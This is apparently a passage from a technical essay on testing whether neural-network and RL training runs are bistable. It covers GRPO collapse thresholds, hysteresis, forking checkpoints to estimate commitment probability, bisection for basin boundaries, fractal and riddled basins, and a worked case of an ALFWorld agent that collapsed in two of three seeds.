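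Suppose one answer leads with probability M and the others share the rest equally. Setting the rate of change to zero gives either the uniform policy, with M = 1/n, or

c = n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M).

The right-hand side is largest at M = ½, so no such leader can persist when c is above n/(4(n − 1)). The uniform policy is stable only when c is above 1/n. For ten answers, these boundaries are 0.278 and 0.10. Every stable policy commits to one answer when c is below 0.10, and only the uniform policy is stable when c is above 0.278. Between the two boundaries, in the range Hwang and Hwang call the window, both kinds of policy are stable and the initial policy decides the outcome.

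| Exploration c | Leading probability at the boundary | Leading probability after commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No boundary; every leader wins | 0.953 |
| 0.15 | 0.161 | 0.839 |
| 0.20 | 0.235 | 0.765 |
| 0.25 | 0.342 | 0.658 |
| 0.30 | No boundary; every policy spreads out | None |

At c = 0.20, a run whose leading answer starts with a probability of 0.20 spreads out until every answer has 0.10. A run whose leading answer starts at 0.30 concentrates on that answer, which ends at 0.765. The same conditions therefore have two attractors, separated by an exact starting probability. This boundary rises as c increases, so preventing collapse takes less exploration early, when no answer has much of a lead.

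The model also predicts hysteresis. If c rises slowly from a committed start, the leader's probability falls to 0.5 as c reaches 0.278 and then drops suddenly to 0.10. If c then falls, the policy stays uniform until c reaches 0.10, when one answer's probability rises to about 0.90.

With exact gradients, the learning rate and the step scaling of an optimizer such as Adam do not change these boundaries. They affect how far each step moves the policy, but not where the reward signal and the exploration term balance. GRPO's normalisation can change the boundaries because it divides the reward signal by its standard deviation in the group. If it does not also divide the exploration term, the balance shifts.

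### Starting a small network from both sides

Hwang and Hwang first tested the idea on a small network that chooses among 256 ordered actions in each of 32 situations. Here exploration pulls each action's probability towards those of its neighbours. Hwang and Hwang computed the boundaries numerically as 0.143 and 0.283. They trained one set of runs from a broad policy and another from a collapsed policy, using two optimizers and two seeds. The table shows the share of situations that had collapsed after 6,000 steps.

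| Exploration | AdamW, broad start | AdamW, collapsed start | SGD, broad start | SGD, collapsed start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.16 | 100% | 100% | 22% | 84% |
| 0.20 | 5% | 100% | 0% | 83% |
| 0.24 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 72% |
| 0.26 | 0% | 75% | 0% | 62% |
| 0.28 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Outside the window, the starting state did not affect the outcome. From 0.20 to 0.26, most situations stayed in their starting state, whichever optimizer trained the network. At 0.28, slightly below the predicted upper boundary, every collapsed situation recovered.

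With AdamW, a version of Adam, the broad policy still collapsed at 0.16, inside the window. Near that policy the gradient was almost entirely noise. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes small steps when the gradient is small, but AdamW keeps its steps about as large as the learning rate, so noise more easily pushed the policy out of the broad state. Using 256 samples per situation instead of 64 reduced the noise and lowered the level of exploration at which the broad policy held, from about 0.185 to 0.172.

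The recoveries under SGD probably have a different cause. In one seed, up to 56% of the collapsed situations recovered within the first 1,000 steps, and Hwang and Hwang suspect the first steps from such an extreme policy were too large. So a two-sided test can fail because restarting disturbs a state that would otherwise have lasted.

The experiments also included a case where theory predicts no window. When only the reward signal was normalised, as in GRPO, runs from both starts reached nearly the same state at every level of exploration, in four seeds. Dividing the exploration term as well brought the window back. The case without a window is a useful control because it shows that using two different starts does not by itself produce two outcomes.

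### Ramps in a language model

The next experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, and 64 exam questions with ten options each. The model answered with a single letter, so Hwang and Hwang could read off the exact probability of every answer. They rewarded each of 16 sampled letters by the share of the other 15 that matched it. With 16 samples, the boundaries are 14/16 of those in the simple model, or 0.0875 and 0.2431.

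Researchers prepared one version of the model that was nearly certain of a letter on each question and another with almost uniform probabilities. Over 900 steps, they raised exploration from 0.14 to 0.30 for the first version and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.06 for the second.

| Seed | Recovery on the way up | Collapse on the way down | Width of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2431 | 0.1080 | 0.135 |
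| 1 | 0.2431 | 0.1080 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.2396 | 0.1187 | 0.121 |
| 3 | 0.2431 | 0.1027 | 0.140 |
| Predicted | 0.2431 | 0.0875 | 0.156 |

All the ramps had the same length, so we cannot check whether slower ones would give narrower loops. But delay alone is a poor explanation for the loops, because it would have made the model recover above 0.2431 and collapse below 0.0875, giving a loop wider than the window. The recoveries came on time or slightly early, and the collapses came 17% to 36% above the lower boundary. We would expect early jumps if noise pushes the model over a shrinking barrier.

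Runs at fixed exploration support this, though less clearly. With exploration at 0.18 and a learning rate of 0.00003, both the broad and collapsed models stayed as they started in all three seeds. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the collapsed model recovered in those seeds, even though 0.18 is well below the predicted boundary. At 0.14, the broad model collapsed in six of seven runs across several learning rates, although it should have been able to stay broad. The precise match with 0.2431 therefore holds for slow learning, and within the window the outcome depends on the seed and learning rate as well as the starting state. Hwang and Hwang suggest that the early recoveries happened because the questions share parameters, which their theory ignores.

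Sharing parameters also limits the sample size. The answers to the 64 questions mostly settled on the same letter together, so each run provides only one observation.

They then repeated the ramps with the usual majority reward, which is given only for the most common letter in the group. The predicted boundaries are 0.363 and 0.766. In four seeds, the model recovered between 0.70 and 0.74 and collapsed between 0.48 and 0.60, so the loops were open but much narrower than the predicted window. When GRPO's normalisation applied only to the reward, three of four seeds showed a loop. In the fourth, the model recovered and collapsed at almost the same value, about 1.39. On its own, that run would have looked like evidence against hysteresis.

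### Why a few seeds can carry weight here

The fixed runs at 0.18 are weak evidence by count alone, because there were only three from each start. But the theory also predicted that the collapsed model would spread out to an average leading probability of 0.755 at that setting, and its three runs ended between 0.68 and 0.77. Hwang and Hwang calculated such values without fitting any parameters to the experiments, so the runs could easily have contradicted them.

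The upward ramp had 45 evaluations after the start. If recovery were equally likely at any of them, it would fall on the predicted one or the one before it about 4% of the time. The chance of this happening in all four seeds would be about 4 in a million if the seeds were independent, but they share a model, a set of questions and a starting point. If something other than what the theory describes determines where the model recovers, it would probably lead to recovery at a similar place in every seed. The four matches would then amount to little more than one coincidence with a 4% chance.

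Predictions for different settings are better evidence than more seeds at one setting. In another test, Hwang and Hwang replaced the pull towards uniform probabilities with a bonus for rare answers, equal to c times the negative logarithm of the answer's share of the group. Near collapse, a group of G samples typically contains G − 1 copies of the leading answer and one other answer. The leading answer receives a majority reward of 1, while the other receives a bonus that is larger by c log(G − 1). Collapse should therefore be avoidable only if c exceeds 1/log(G − 1), which is 0.514 for groups of 8 and 0.241 for groups of 64.

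They calculated eight thresholds, covering four group sizes with the bonus added either before or after GRPO's normalisation. For each threshold, they trained a nearly uniform model with two seeds at 0.8 times the predicted value and two at about 1.2 times. All 16 runs below the thresholds collapsed, and none of the 16 above did. Lucky seeds would be a hard way to explain this, since the thresholds ranged from 0.24 to 1.45.

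For groups of 16 and 64, they also started from a collapsed model. With the bonus added after normalisation, this model stayed collapsed at a setting where the nearly uniform one did not collapse. The two starts again ended differently, but the test provides little evidence about models that have only just collapsed, because this one was extreme. It left a probability of only about 2 in 100 million for all the other letters, so most questions never produced a second answer and got no reward signal of their own. The model could still learn, since it recovered at higher settings.

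A final set of 132 runs used new seeds with the same code, settings and criteria. None ended on the wrong side of a boundary, even though one setting was only 0.5% above one. This strongly supports the theory in the two outer regimes, where it allows a single outcome. Inside the windows, the values at which runs switched outcomes still moved by one grid step from seed to seed.

The most realistic experiment provides less evidence about bistability. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model wrote full solutions to 128 problems, eight at a time. With no bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems collapsed across six seeds. With a bonus of 0.6, just above the predicted threshold of 0.514, at most 2% did. Hwang and Hwang started none of these runs from a collapsed model, so the results show that the bonus prevents collapse, but not whether a collapsed model would stay collapsed at the same setting. The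 model's average accuracy on a single attempt was also lower with the bonus, at 37% compared with 48% without it.

### A trap that depends on the initial policy

A second case shows that training can have two attractors even if ordinary runs reach only one. In *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) study an agent that chooses between two branches, S and E. Each branch presents two of three features, and the agent has to reproduce their values from a two-dimensional internal code. Some features must therefore share a direction in the code, and the agent confuses them if they appear together.

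On branch S, features 1 and 2 never appear together, so an agent that always chooses S does best by encoding them in the same direction. On branch E they do appear together, and this encoding performs badly. In one example, the agent earns 0 on S and −0.5 on E, so S is the better choice under its current encoding. But if it switched to E and refitted its encoding, it would earn 0.5.

Let p be the probability of choosing E. It changes at the rate

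p′ = p(1 − p)(δ − D(p)),

where δ is the extra base reward for E, and D(p) is the extra error on E under the best code for the agent's current data. D is 1 as long as p is below 0.382 and falls to −1 by the time p reaches 0.618. For δ = 0.5, the two terms in the last bracket cancel at p ≈ 0.436. Every agent that starts below this value ends up always choosing S, and every agent that starts above it ends up always choosing E.

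This proves bistability, including the exact boundary, but only for a model in which the code refits perfectly after every policy change. When the code and the policy learn at the same time, Shi and colleagues prove only that agents close to either end state return to it, so the full basins could have a different shape.

They next trained neural networks with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, starting the agents with either a low or a high preference for E. With a two-dimensional code, only 4 of the 100 agents that started with a low preference ended up favouring E, compared with all 100 that started with a high preference. The high-preference group earned 0.131 more on average. With a 64-dimensional code, where features need not share directions, all the agents ended up favouring E from either start.

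The difference between 4 and 100 is far too large to be chance, and the 64-dimensional agents show that the two starts do not always lead to different outcomes. Some low-preference agents might still have switched to E with more training. A separate experiment varied the code instead of the policy. All agents began by choosing E half the time, but some had a code fitted to data from S and others a code fitted to data from E. In every setting tested, all 40 continuations from each code moved towards the branch their code suited. So the initial policy alone does not determine the outcome, and a test that copied only the policy would miss part of the training state.

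Shi and colleagues also trained agents in the ordinary way on a longer task with four stages. At each stage, the agent could leave with a small reward or try to advance towards a larger one. For each code size, they did 60 runs from three initial policies, an average of 20 per policy. Neither code size showed a second class of outcome. Trying to advance earned less than leaving in all 60 runs with the two-dimensional code, and more than leaving in all 60 with the larger code.

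If an initial policy gives the same result in 20 of 20 runs, the rate of any other result could still be as high as 14% (the one-sided 95% upper bound). So the longer task may have no second attractor, or it may have one that ordinary training rarely reaches. The measure also recorded only the sign of a difference in returns, which could hide variation between agents. The two code sizes are different settings, so comparing their results can't show whether either has two attractors.

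Another experiment on the same task resembles ecology's non-recovery test. Shi and colleagues took pretrained agents with the two-dimensional code and continued each one in two ways. One copy always started at the first stage, while the other temporarily started at all four stages and then returned to normal training. In all 20 pairs, the second copy earned more reward, and it kept its advantage after normal training resumed. We would expect this if the temporary change had moved the agents into another basin. However, the agents might instead have learned something useful that the other copies would eventually have learned. Telling these explanations apart would require a longer run.

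### A threshold in a setting is not a boundary between states

A basin is a set of starting states, but researchers sometimes use the word for ranges of a setting, such as the learning rates at which training works and the higher ones at which it collapses. The learning rate that separates those ranges is a threshold, which we find by varying the setting from the same start. To find the boundary of a basin, we vary the start and keep the setting fixed. In the double well, the tilt h = 0.385 is a threshold and the point x = 0 is a boundary.

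*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* gives a clear example of a threshold. In asynchronous training, a slightly outdated copy of the model generates the answers and is refreshed only every S updates. The paper varies S and the learning rate in two Llama models. Runs stayed stable when S times the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. In further runs with S = 32, the larger model stayed stable at 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ for about 1,400 updates, which narrowed the gap.

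The time of collapse was just as regular. It came after 32, 64, 160 and 320 updates at learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁷, 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁷, so the learning rate times the number of updates was the same each time. This is why the three seeds mentioned at the beginning collapsed in the same batch. At the lowest rate, all three collapsed in the tenth batch. At the highest rate, the collapse came in the first batch, so a difference of fewer than 32 updates would not have shown up.

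All the seeds started from the same pretrained model and differed only in data order and sampled answers. If that model had been close to a separatrix, this randomness should have sent some runs to collapse and others to success. Instead, the setting determined the outcome every time. Seeds could still split very close to the threshold, especially in systems where the delay depends on machine speed. Two runs with the same nominal settings might then fall on opposite sides of the threshold because their actual delays differed, which would not be evidence of bistability.

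These experiments do not rule out a second attractor at the stable settings, because no run started from a collapsed model and the researchers stopped each run once it had collapsed. A researcher could test for one by taking the larger model after it has collapsed at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ with S = 32 and continuing to train it at 8 × 10⁻⁸, where the pretrained model stayed stable. If it recovers, the experiments show only a threshold in the learning rate, but if it stays collapsed, both states may be stable at that setting. The loss penalizes moving away from the pretrained model, so training would push the model somewhat towards recovery even if every answer failed.

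## Locating the boundary between the outcomes

If a working model keeps working and a collapsed one stays collapsed when both are trained further under identical conditions, a boundary, called the separatrix, must lie somewhere between their training states. A claim to have located it also implies that the outcome of a new run will depend on which side of the stated location the run starts.

The point where two training curves separate does not locate a boundary between outcomes. In the noise-free double well, runs that start at 0.01 and −0.01 are on opposite sides of the boundary from the beginning, but each takes about 4 time units to get halfway to its attractor. On a plot they seem to separate at around time 3, although their starting points had already decided the outcome. With noise, curves can also separate before the outcome is decided. At D = 0.01, runs that have separated to 0.05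 and −0.05 each still have a 31% chance of ending on the other's side. Curves can also separate when there is no boundary, for example if every run learns the same skill but at a different time.

### Forks and commitment probability

Forking a run shows when its outcome was decided. The procedure has four steps.

1. Save the complete training state, not just the weights, at regular intervals. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, this includes the older copy of the model that generates the answers.
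2. Choose a checkpoint and continue it many times to the original training horizon. Use a new data order and new sampling each time, and keep everything else the same.
3. Classify each continuation by the rule used for the original runs.
4. Calculate the share that ended in each outcome, which estimates the commitment probability, and repeat this for earlier and later checkpoints.

Suppose a run collapsed, and you fork it 20 times from each of three earlier steps. Six forks from step 100 also collapse, as do 10 from step 200 and 19 from step 300. The run probably crossed the boundary around step 200. By step 300 it was almost certain to collapse, even if its score still looked normal.

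With noise, the boundary is a band. In the noisy double well at D = 0.01, a run that starts at 0 has a 50% probability of reaching +1 first. The probability rises to about 69% for a start at 0.05 and 98% for a start at 0.2. It is between 10% and 90% for starting points in a band about 0.26 wide.

Twenty forks give only a rough estimate of the commitment probability. If 10 of them collapse, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 73%. With 50 collapses in 100 forks, it narrows to between 40% and 60%. States far from the boundary are easier to classify, because if all 20 forks collapse, the interval runs from 83% to 100%. A fork takes less compute than a new run, but 20 forks from the middle of a run still take as much as ten full runs.

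However many forks a researcher makes from one parent, they measure only that parent's future and do not replace independent runs. Suppose we take m parents, make n forks of each, and write q for a parent's commitment probability. The variance of the estimated overall outcome rate is

[Var(q) + E(q(1 − q))/n]/m.

Adding forks shrinks only the second term. If half of all parents are certain to collapse and the other half are certain to work, that term is already zero. Five parents with 20 forks each would then give 100 results, but only as much information as five independent runs.

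### Bisection between two states

Once we have one state that nearly always leads to success and another that nearly always leads to collapse, we can search for the boundary between them. We build the state halfway between the two, fork it, and see which outcome is more common. We then replace the endpoint that leads to that outcome with the halfway state, and repeat. In the double well, a search between −1 and 2 tries 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 and −0.0625, closing in on 0. Each round halves the interval, so ten rounds reduce it to about a thousandth of its original length. With noise, further rounds help little once the halfway state has a commitment probability near one half.

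Building the halfway state is harder for neural networks than for a single number. Separately trained networks usually have a loss barrier between them, so a mixture of their weights may perform badly and train towards some third outcome. Two forks of the same parent, saved soon after they split, are a better choice. Researchers can mix the optimizer's running averages in the same proportion as the weights, or reset them for every state in the search, including the two ends.

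Bisection can also return a boundary where there is none. Suppose x changes at the rate x′ = −x, so that every run ends at 0, and a researcher stops at time 2 and counts a run as failed if x is still above 0.5. Starts above 3.69 fail, so a search between 0 and 10 will settle on 3.69. If the researcher waits until time 4, the apparent boundary moves to 27.3 and every start in the original range succeeds. A real boundary between basins stays in the same place when the runs are longer, so repeating the last few rounds with longer runs is a useful check.

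### One line and the rest of the surface

A search along one line through weight space shows only where that line crosses the boundary. The earlier network that computes w₂·w₁·x has its separatrix at w₁ + w₂ = 0. A search from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) finds a crossing at (0, 0), which would also fit a boundary at w₁ = 0. A second search, from (2, −1) to (−2, −1), rules out w₁ = 0 because it finds a crossing at (1, −1) instead of (0, −1).

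Two lines are enough here only because we assumed the boundary is straight and the network has two weights. A network with 12,000 weights has an 11,999-dimensional boundary, which may curve or fold in directions no one has searched. A coloured map of outcomes on a plane shows only a two-dimensional slice. Hwang and Hwang could state an exact boundary in their simplest model because one number, the leading answer's probability, described the whole state.

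Researchers may suspect that a single number also separates the states of a real network, for example that a model will collapse once the entropy of its outputs falls below 0.5. To test this, they can collect states with an entropy close to 0.5 from many runs and fork each one 20 times. If entropy marks the boundary, about half of each state's forks should collapse, with between 5 and 15 collapsing for nearly every state. If the outcome depends on something else, nearly all forks will collapse from some states and hardly any from others. The average could be 50% in both cases, so researchers need to report the results for each state.

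### When copies of a network stop separating

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues introduced instability analysis, which uses forks to study where networks end up in weight space. They trained an image network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and different random changes to the images. They then measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the error stayed less than 2 percentage points above the average of the two ends, they called the network stable from step k.

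| Network | Training data | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | The start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

When copies of the larger networks split at the start of training, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing. The table uses error on test images. Measured by error on training images, ResNet-50 became stable later and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any step tested. Each figure averages nine comparisons from only three sets of initial weights.

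Copies made late in training have less time to move apart, which could by itself make them look more stable. Frankle and colleagues checked this for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by restarting the learning-rate schedule and training every pair of copies for the full number of steps, and the results were indistinguishable from the originals. Studies of collapse need a similar check, because a fork from a late checkpoint may seem certain to succeed only because the run ends soon afterwards.

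In "The Butterfly Effect", Kwok and colleagues instead gave both copies the same later randomness and changed the weights of one. Besides the single-weight changes described earlier, they tried changes of many sizes, measured relative to the network's random initial weights. At the start of training, a change of 0.01% in either a random direction or the direction of a training step reliably led to a large barrier. Halfway through training, only a change of 10% still had a visible effect. A wider, shallower network, larger batches, or a longer warm-up (the period in which the learning rate gradually rises) made training more stable, while Adam and weight decay made it less stable. Even combining the wider network with a longer warm-up did not remove the barriers caused by changes at the start.

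Kwok and colleagues write in a summary for the ICML conference that pretrained networks learn different solutions only after changes much larger than ordinary random effects. This is a useful rule of thumb for fine-tuning, but ordinary randomness alone produced the barriers that Juneja and colleagues found between fine-tuned copies of BERT.

A pair of runs with shared randomness shows whether a change in the weights matters for one particular sequence of random events. To test whether a state leads to the same outcome across many sequences, which is what a commitment probability measures, the forks need fresh randomness.

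### Why sensitivity is not evidence of two outcomes

A network can be very sensitive to small changes and still have only one behavioural outcome. In the experiments of Frankle and colleagues, copies of ResNet-20 that split at the start of training ended on opposite sides of a large barrier, yet accuracy was 91.7% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across initial weights. Copies also ended in different places in the experiments of Kwok and colleagues, who chose the length of training so that their networks reached similar performance.

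Even when unstable networks perform worse, their results may not split into separate groups. Frankle and colleagues also removed most of the weights from their networks and trained the remaining ones from their original starting values. The unstable reduced networks ended 2.4 to 3.2 points below the full ones, but the standard deviation across initial weights was under 0.2 points, so they all fell short by about the same amount.

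Kwok and colleagues found that tiny changes at the start of training reliably separated the copies. If there were only two basins with one smooth boundary between them, a tiny change would matter only for the few starting points next to that boundary. The finding therefore suggests that training has a very large number of possible end points, or that the boundaries between them are extremely intricate.

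Both studies base their conclusions on barriers in the loss or error, so the "loss basins" of Kwok and colleagues are regions of low loss, not basins of attraction.

The same experiments could test for a behavioural split if researchers classified every copy as working or collapsed and counted the pairs with one of each. If both networks worked in each of 50 independent pairs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of mixed pairs would be 5.8%. That would rule out frequent splits in behaviour from those starts, however large the barriers were.

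### Fractal boundaries and the uncertainty exponent

A boundary is not always smooth. In the double well, it is the single point 0. If starts are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and we know each one only to within ε, the outcome is uncertain for those within ε of 0, which make up a fraction ε of the total. Knowing the starts ten times more precisely therefore reduces the number of uncertain ones to a tenth.

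More generally, the share of uncertain starts often follows

f(ε) ∝ ε^α,

where α is the uncertainty exponent. It is 1 for a smooth boundary and less than 1 for a fractal one, which shows new folds at every magnification. To make the uncertain share k times smaller, we need k^(1/α) times more precision. A tenfold gain in predictability takes 100 times more precision if α is 0.5, and ten billion times more if α is 0.1. *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) gives an example from a mathematical model of nerve cells. There, a tenfold gain takes about 400,000 times more precision, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.18.

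If the boundary is fractal, bisection still finds a crossing, but the line may cross the boundary many times, and searching along a slightly different line may give a very different crossing.

### Riddled basins

Ly and Gong (2025) argue in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* that neural network training may have riddled basins, a more extreme geometry than an ordinary fractal boundary. A basin is riddled if, in any neighbourhood of any starting state in it, however small, a positive share of the states lead elsewhere. With an ordinary fractal boundary, almost every starting state has some small neighbourhood entirely within its own basin.

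The explanation begins with symmetry. If two hidden units have exactly the same weights, they receive the same updates and stay identical, so training cannot leave the set of networks in which those units match. Suppose training moves chaotically within this set and never settles down. Training usually draws nearby networks towards the set, but at certain points it pushes them away, and they may end up at another attractor. The chaotic motion repeatedly comes close to these points, so escape routes run through every part of the set's basin.

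Ly and Gong first studied a network with two hidden units and four weights. During training, the units become identical, exact opposites, or neither, and in the last case the weights usually grow without limit. The geometry depended on the learning rate, with no riddling at 0.1, a mixture of riddled and ordinary regions at 1, and full riddling at 2.7.

They then trained VGG-12, an image network cut down to 12,036 weights, on handwritten digits with half of the training labels deliberately wrong. They defined a destination by which hidden units had weights close to zero after 30 epochs. To estimate the exponents, they trained pairs of networks from nearly identical starts at many levels of precision. They also measured how often the two networks in a pair gave different predictions, and repeated this for a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive.

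| Network | What they compared | Pairs at each precision | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden units | Final relation between the units | 10,000 | About 0.08 |
| VGG-12, half the labels wrong | Which units vanished | 500 | 0.000 ± 0.002 |
| VGG-12, half the labels wrong | Predictions (2.9% differed) | 250 | 0.00 ± 0.01 |
| VGG-12, correct labels | Which units vanished | 250 | −0.003 ± 0.007 |
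| VGG-12, correct labels | Predictions (3.5% differed) | 250 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| BERT | Predictions (27% differed) | 50 | −0.001 ± 0.004 |

These exponents strongly suggest that greater precision hardly helps to predict the final weights in these experiments. Even when Ly and Gong changed only the last binary digit of one weight in VGG-12, 47.7% of pairs reached different destinations. The learning rate mattered too. With correct labels, lowering it from 0.1 to 0.001 cut the disagreement between predictions to about 0.4%. But in most configurations they tested, the learning rates that made results reproducible also made training worse.

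### What the destinations have in common

Networks that end training in different basins may still behave identically. In the smallest network, reversing the signs of all of a unit's weights leaves the output unchanged, so for every network with opposite units there is one with identical units that computes the same function.

From a 255 by 255 grid of starting points, VGG-12 reached 1,772 different destinations. Networks whose weights all approached zero performed at chance level. The rest averaged 97.6% accuracy on test images, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so judged by accuracy there are only two kinds of outcome, working and failed. The exponent of 0.000 was calculated by counting any change in the set of vanished units as a different outcome, so it describes the boundaries among all 1,772 destinations. A claim about collapse would need a separate exponent for the boundary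 between working and failed networks.

The differences in predictions show that the networks did not all learn the same function, but they do not show that the networks fall into separate groups. Two networks that each get 97.6% of images right can disagree on at most 4.8% of them, so a disagreement of 2.9% is large for networks this accurate.

The 27% disagreement between BERT models is harder to interpret. Every pair might have disagreed on roughly a quarter of the reviews. Or a third of the models might have failed, each giving one answer to every review, with either answer equally likely, while the others agreed perfectly. If half the reviews were positive, the average disagreement would then be about 28%. A histogram of the models' accuracies could distinguish these cases, but an average over pairs cannot.

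The outcomes may also not be final. Ly and Gong expect the map to change with further training, although test accuracy levels off after about 30 epochs. Some units that had not vanished by then might vanish later, so part of the map could reflect how far training had progressed rather than where it would end.

Finally, no computer experiment can examine arbitrarily small distances. Suppose the difference between two copies doubles every 100 steps early in training. A difference in the seventh decimal place would grow to about 1 within 2,400 steps, and these VGG-12 runs last about 14,000. Every change the computer can represent would then have the same effect, even if the boundaries became smooth at some much finer scale. This could happen without exponential growth. Kwok and colleagues found that the growth was not exponential, but that changes of different sizes still produced nearly the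 same growth in distance over training. We would therefore expect a flat line down to the last digit from either riddled basins or boundaries that are merely too fine to resolve.

The revised version of the paper, from September 2026, takes account of this by adding the comparisons of predictions and the tests with correct labels and BERT, and by calling riddling "a candidate organizing principle". The accompanying code has a more confident title, in which fractal basin geometry "sets fundamental limits" to predictability. The paper's cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the mathematics establishes a route to riddling in a network with four weights, while the results for larger networks are consistent with riddling but do not prove it.

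Researchers who have found a split between working and collapsed runs can do a small version of this test. They choose starting points near the crossing that bisection found, pair each with a slightly altered copy, and train both with the same randomness. They count the pairs in which one model works and the other collapses. If 10 of 50 pairs are mixed and the boundary is smooth, making the alterations ten times smaller should leave about one mixed pair in 50. If the number stays near 10, the crossing is a poor guide to where the boundary lies even a short distance away.

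## A worked case: an agent that collapsed in two of three runs

Wang called a training recipe bistable after three runs ended with scores of 0%, 0% and 85%. The runs' earlier scores complicate that claim, because one of the collapsed agents did very well early on, and the successful one scored zero for a time before it recovered.

### The set-up

Wang used GRPO to train Qwen3 language models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In each training step, the model tried eight tasks four times each, with up to 50 actions per attempt. It received a reward of 10 for completing a task, nothing for failing, and a small penalty for invalid actions. A run lasted 150 steps, or roughly 18 to 24 hours, and the larger models needed eight graphics cards.

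With each action, the agent also wrote a prediction of what it would observe next, such as its location and the state of a container. Wang first rewarded accurate predictions. With GRPO's usual scoring and a constant reward coefficient, every run on ALFWorld collapsed, at all three model sizes.

The explanation is that GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all four attempts at a task fail, they differ mainly in their prediction rewards, λsᵢ, and attempt i gets the score

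λ(sᵢ − s̄)/(λσ + ε) ≈ (sᵢ − s̄)/σ,

where s̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of s in the group and ε is a tiny constant. The coefficient λ cancels, so even a very small prediction reward drives the update at full strength. The model then learns to do predictable things. One collapsed agent repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for a healthy one. Cutting λ to a tenth did not prevent the collapse, but removing the division by σ did.

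The bistability claim concerns a different recipe, in which Wang left the reward unchanged and added an auxiliary loss, with a weight of 0.1, that trained the model directly to write the correct prediction. Three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with this loss completed 68.6%, 57.9% and 52.1% of 140 test games, compared with 42.9%, 40.7% and 48.6% without it. Shuffling the correct predictions between situations worked about as well, so the gain apparently did not come from learning to predict.

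### Three histories and their controls

None of those smaller models collapsed, but the 8-billion-parameter model did in two of three runs. With seed 0, its success rate fell to zero at steps 15 to 20 and stayed there. With seed 42, it had the same early slump and scored zero in three checks, but recovered and ended at 85.0% on the 140 games. The run with seed 96 was ahead of the others through step 40, when it scored 71.9%, but fell to zero near step 85.

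Wang also trained single runs with other settings. The table shows the average of each run's last six 32-episode checks during training and the final model's score on the 140 games.

| Auxiliary training | Seed | Last six checks | 140 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, full weight | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correct predictions, full weight | 42 | 72.4% | 85.0% |
| Correct predictions, full weight | 96 | 0.0% | Pending |
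| Correct predictions, half weight | 0 | 65.1% | Pending |
| Shuffled predictions, full weight | 0 | 78.6% | 79.3% |
| None, but the prompt asks for predictions | 0 | 47.4% | 52.1% |
| None (baseline) | 0 | 32.8% | 45.0% |

The first version of the paper, which Wang posted on 23 July 2026, had one seed per setting and relied on the checks made during training. The revised version added the 140-game evaluation, which changed some results. The 8-billion-parameter baseline rose by 12 points, so it no longer seemed worse than the 4-billion-parameter one. One of the smaller models fell from 49.5% to 38.6%. Changes of this size matter when comparing working models, but they are too small to explain the difference between 0% and 85%.

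Two of the runs had no 140-game result when Wang froze the data. For seed 96 this hardly matters, because it had no successes in the 192 episodes of its last six checks. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its average success rate over those checks is 1.5%.

### The argument for two attractors

Wang gives several reasons to think the runs reached two distinct attractors. Seeds 0 and 42 entered the same early slump, but only one recovered. The failed state has an identifiable mechanism, in which the model masters the prediction format but can learn almost nothing from the task reward. The run that recovered did better than any other run trained on correct predictions. Seed 96 ended at zero rather than at an intermediate value, which Wang takes as a sign that the outcomes form two peaks rather than a continuum.

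The paper calls the two attractors a hypothesis and says that the six runs (all those in the table except the baseline) support "a structural description, not a rate estimate".

After four of the six runs, only seed 0 had collapsed, and the collapse looked to Wang like a rare accident. After the last two, the half-weight run and seed 96, Wang concluded instead that the risk was concentrated in correct predictions at full weight. Since two runs changed the conclusion this much, two more might change it again.

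### A real difference, but few runs to form groups

The first of the five claims, that runs differ, is secure. The 95% interval for the successful agent's success rate is 78.2% to 90.0%, while the upper limit for the agent that failed all 140 games is 2.7%. This gap is also much larger than the ordinary variation between seeds, since healthy 4-billion-parameter models with the same settings differed by only 4 to 17 points.

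The second claim, that outcomes form separate groups, has much less support, because only three runs share a configuration. A single-peaked distribution of success rates could give two runs at zero and one above 85% in up to 6.7% of experiments. The evidence is even weaker than this figure implies, because the 85% cut-off comes from the result.

Adding the three controls does not help. The six averages from the end of training are 0%, 0%, 47.4%, 65.1%, 72.4% and 78.6%, and the largest gap covers 60% of their range. Six scores drawn from a uniform distribution would have a gap that large about 12% of the time. The six runs also come from four different configurations, so even a clear split could reflect the settings.

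The shared mechanism is better evidence than the scores, because two models can both fail every task for unrelated reasons. But Wang directly measured response length in the failed state only for seed 0. Seed 96 collapsed much later and from a high score, so it may have failed in another way. Running both collapsed models on the same tasks and comparing their responses would check this and take little compute.

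### Have the outcomes lasted?

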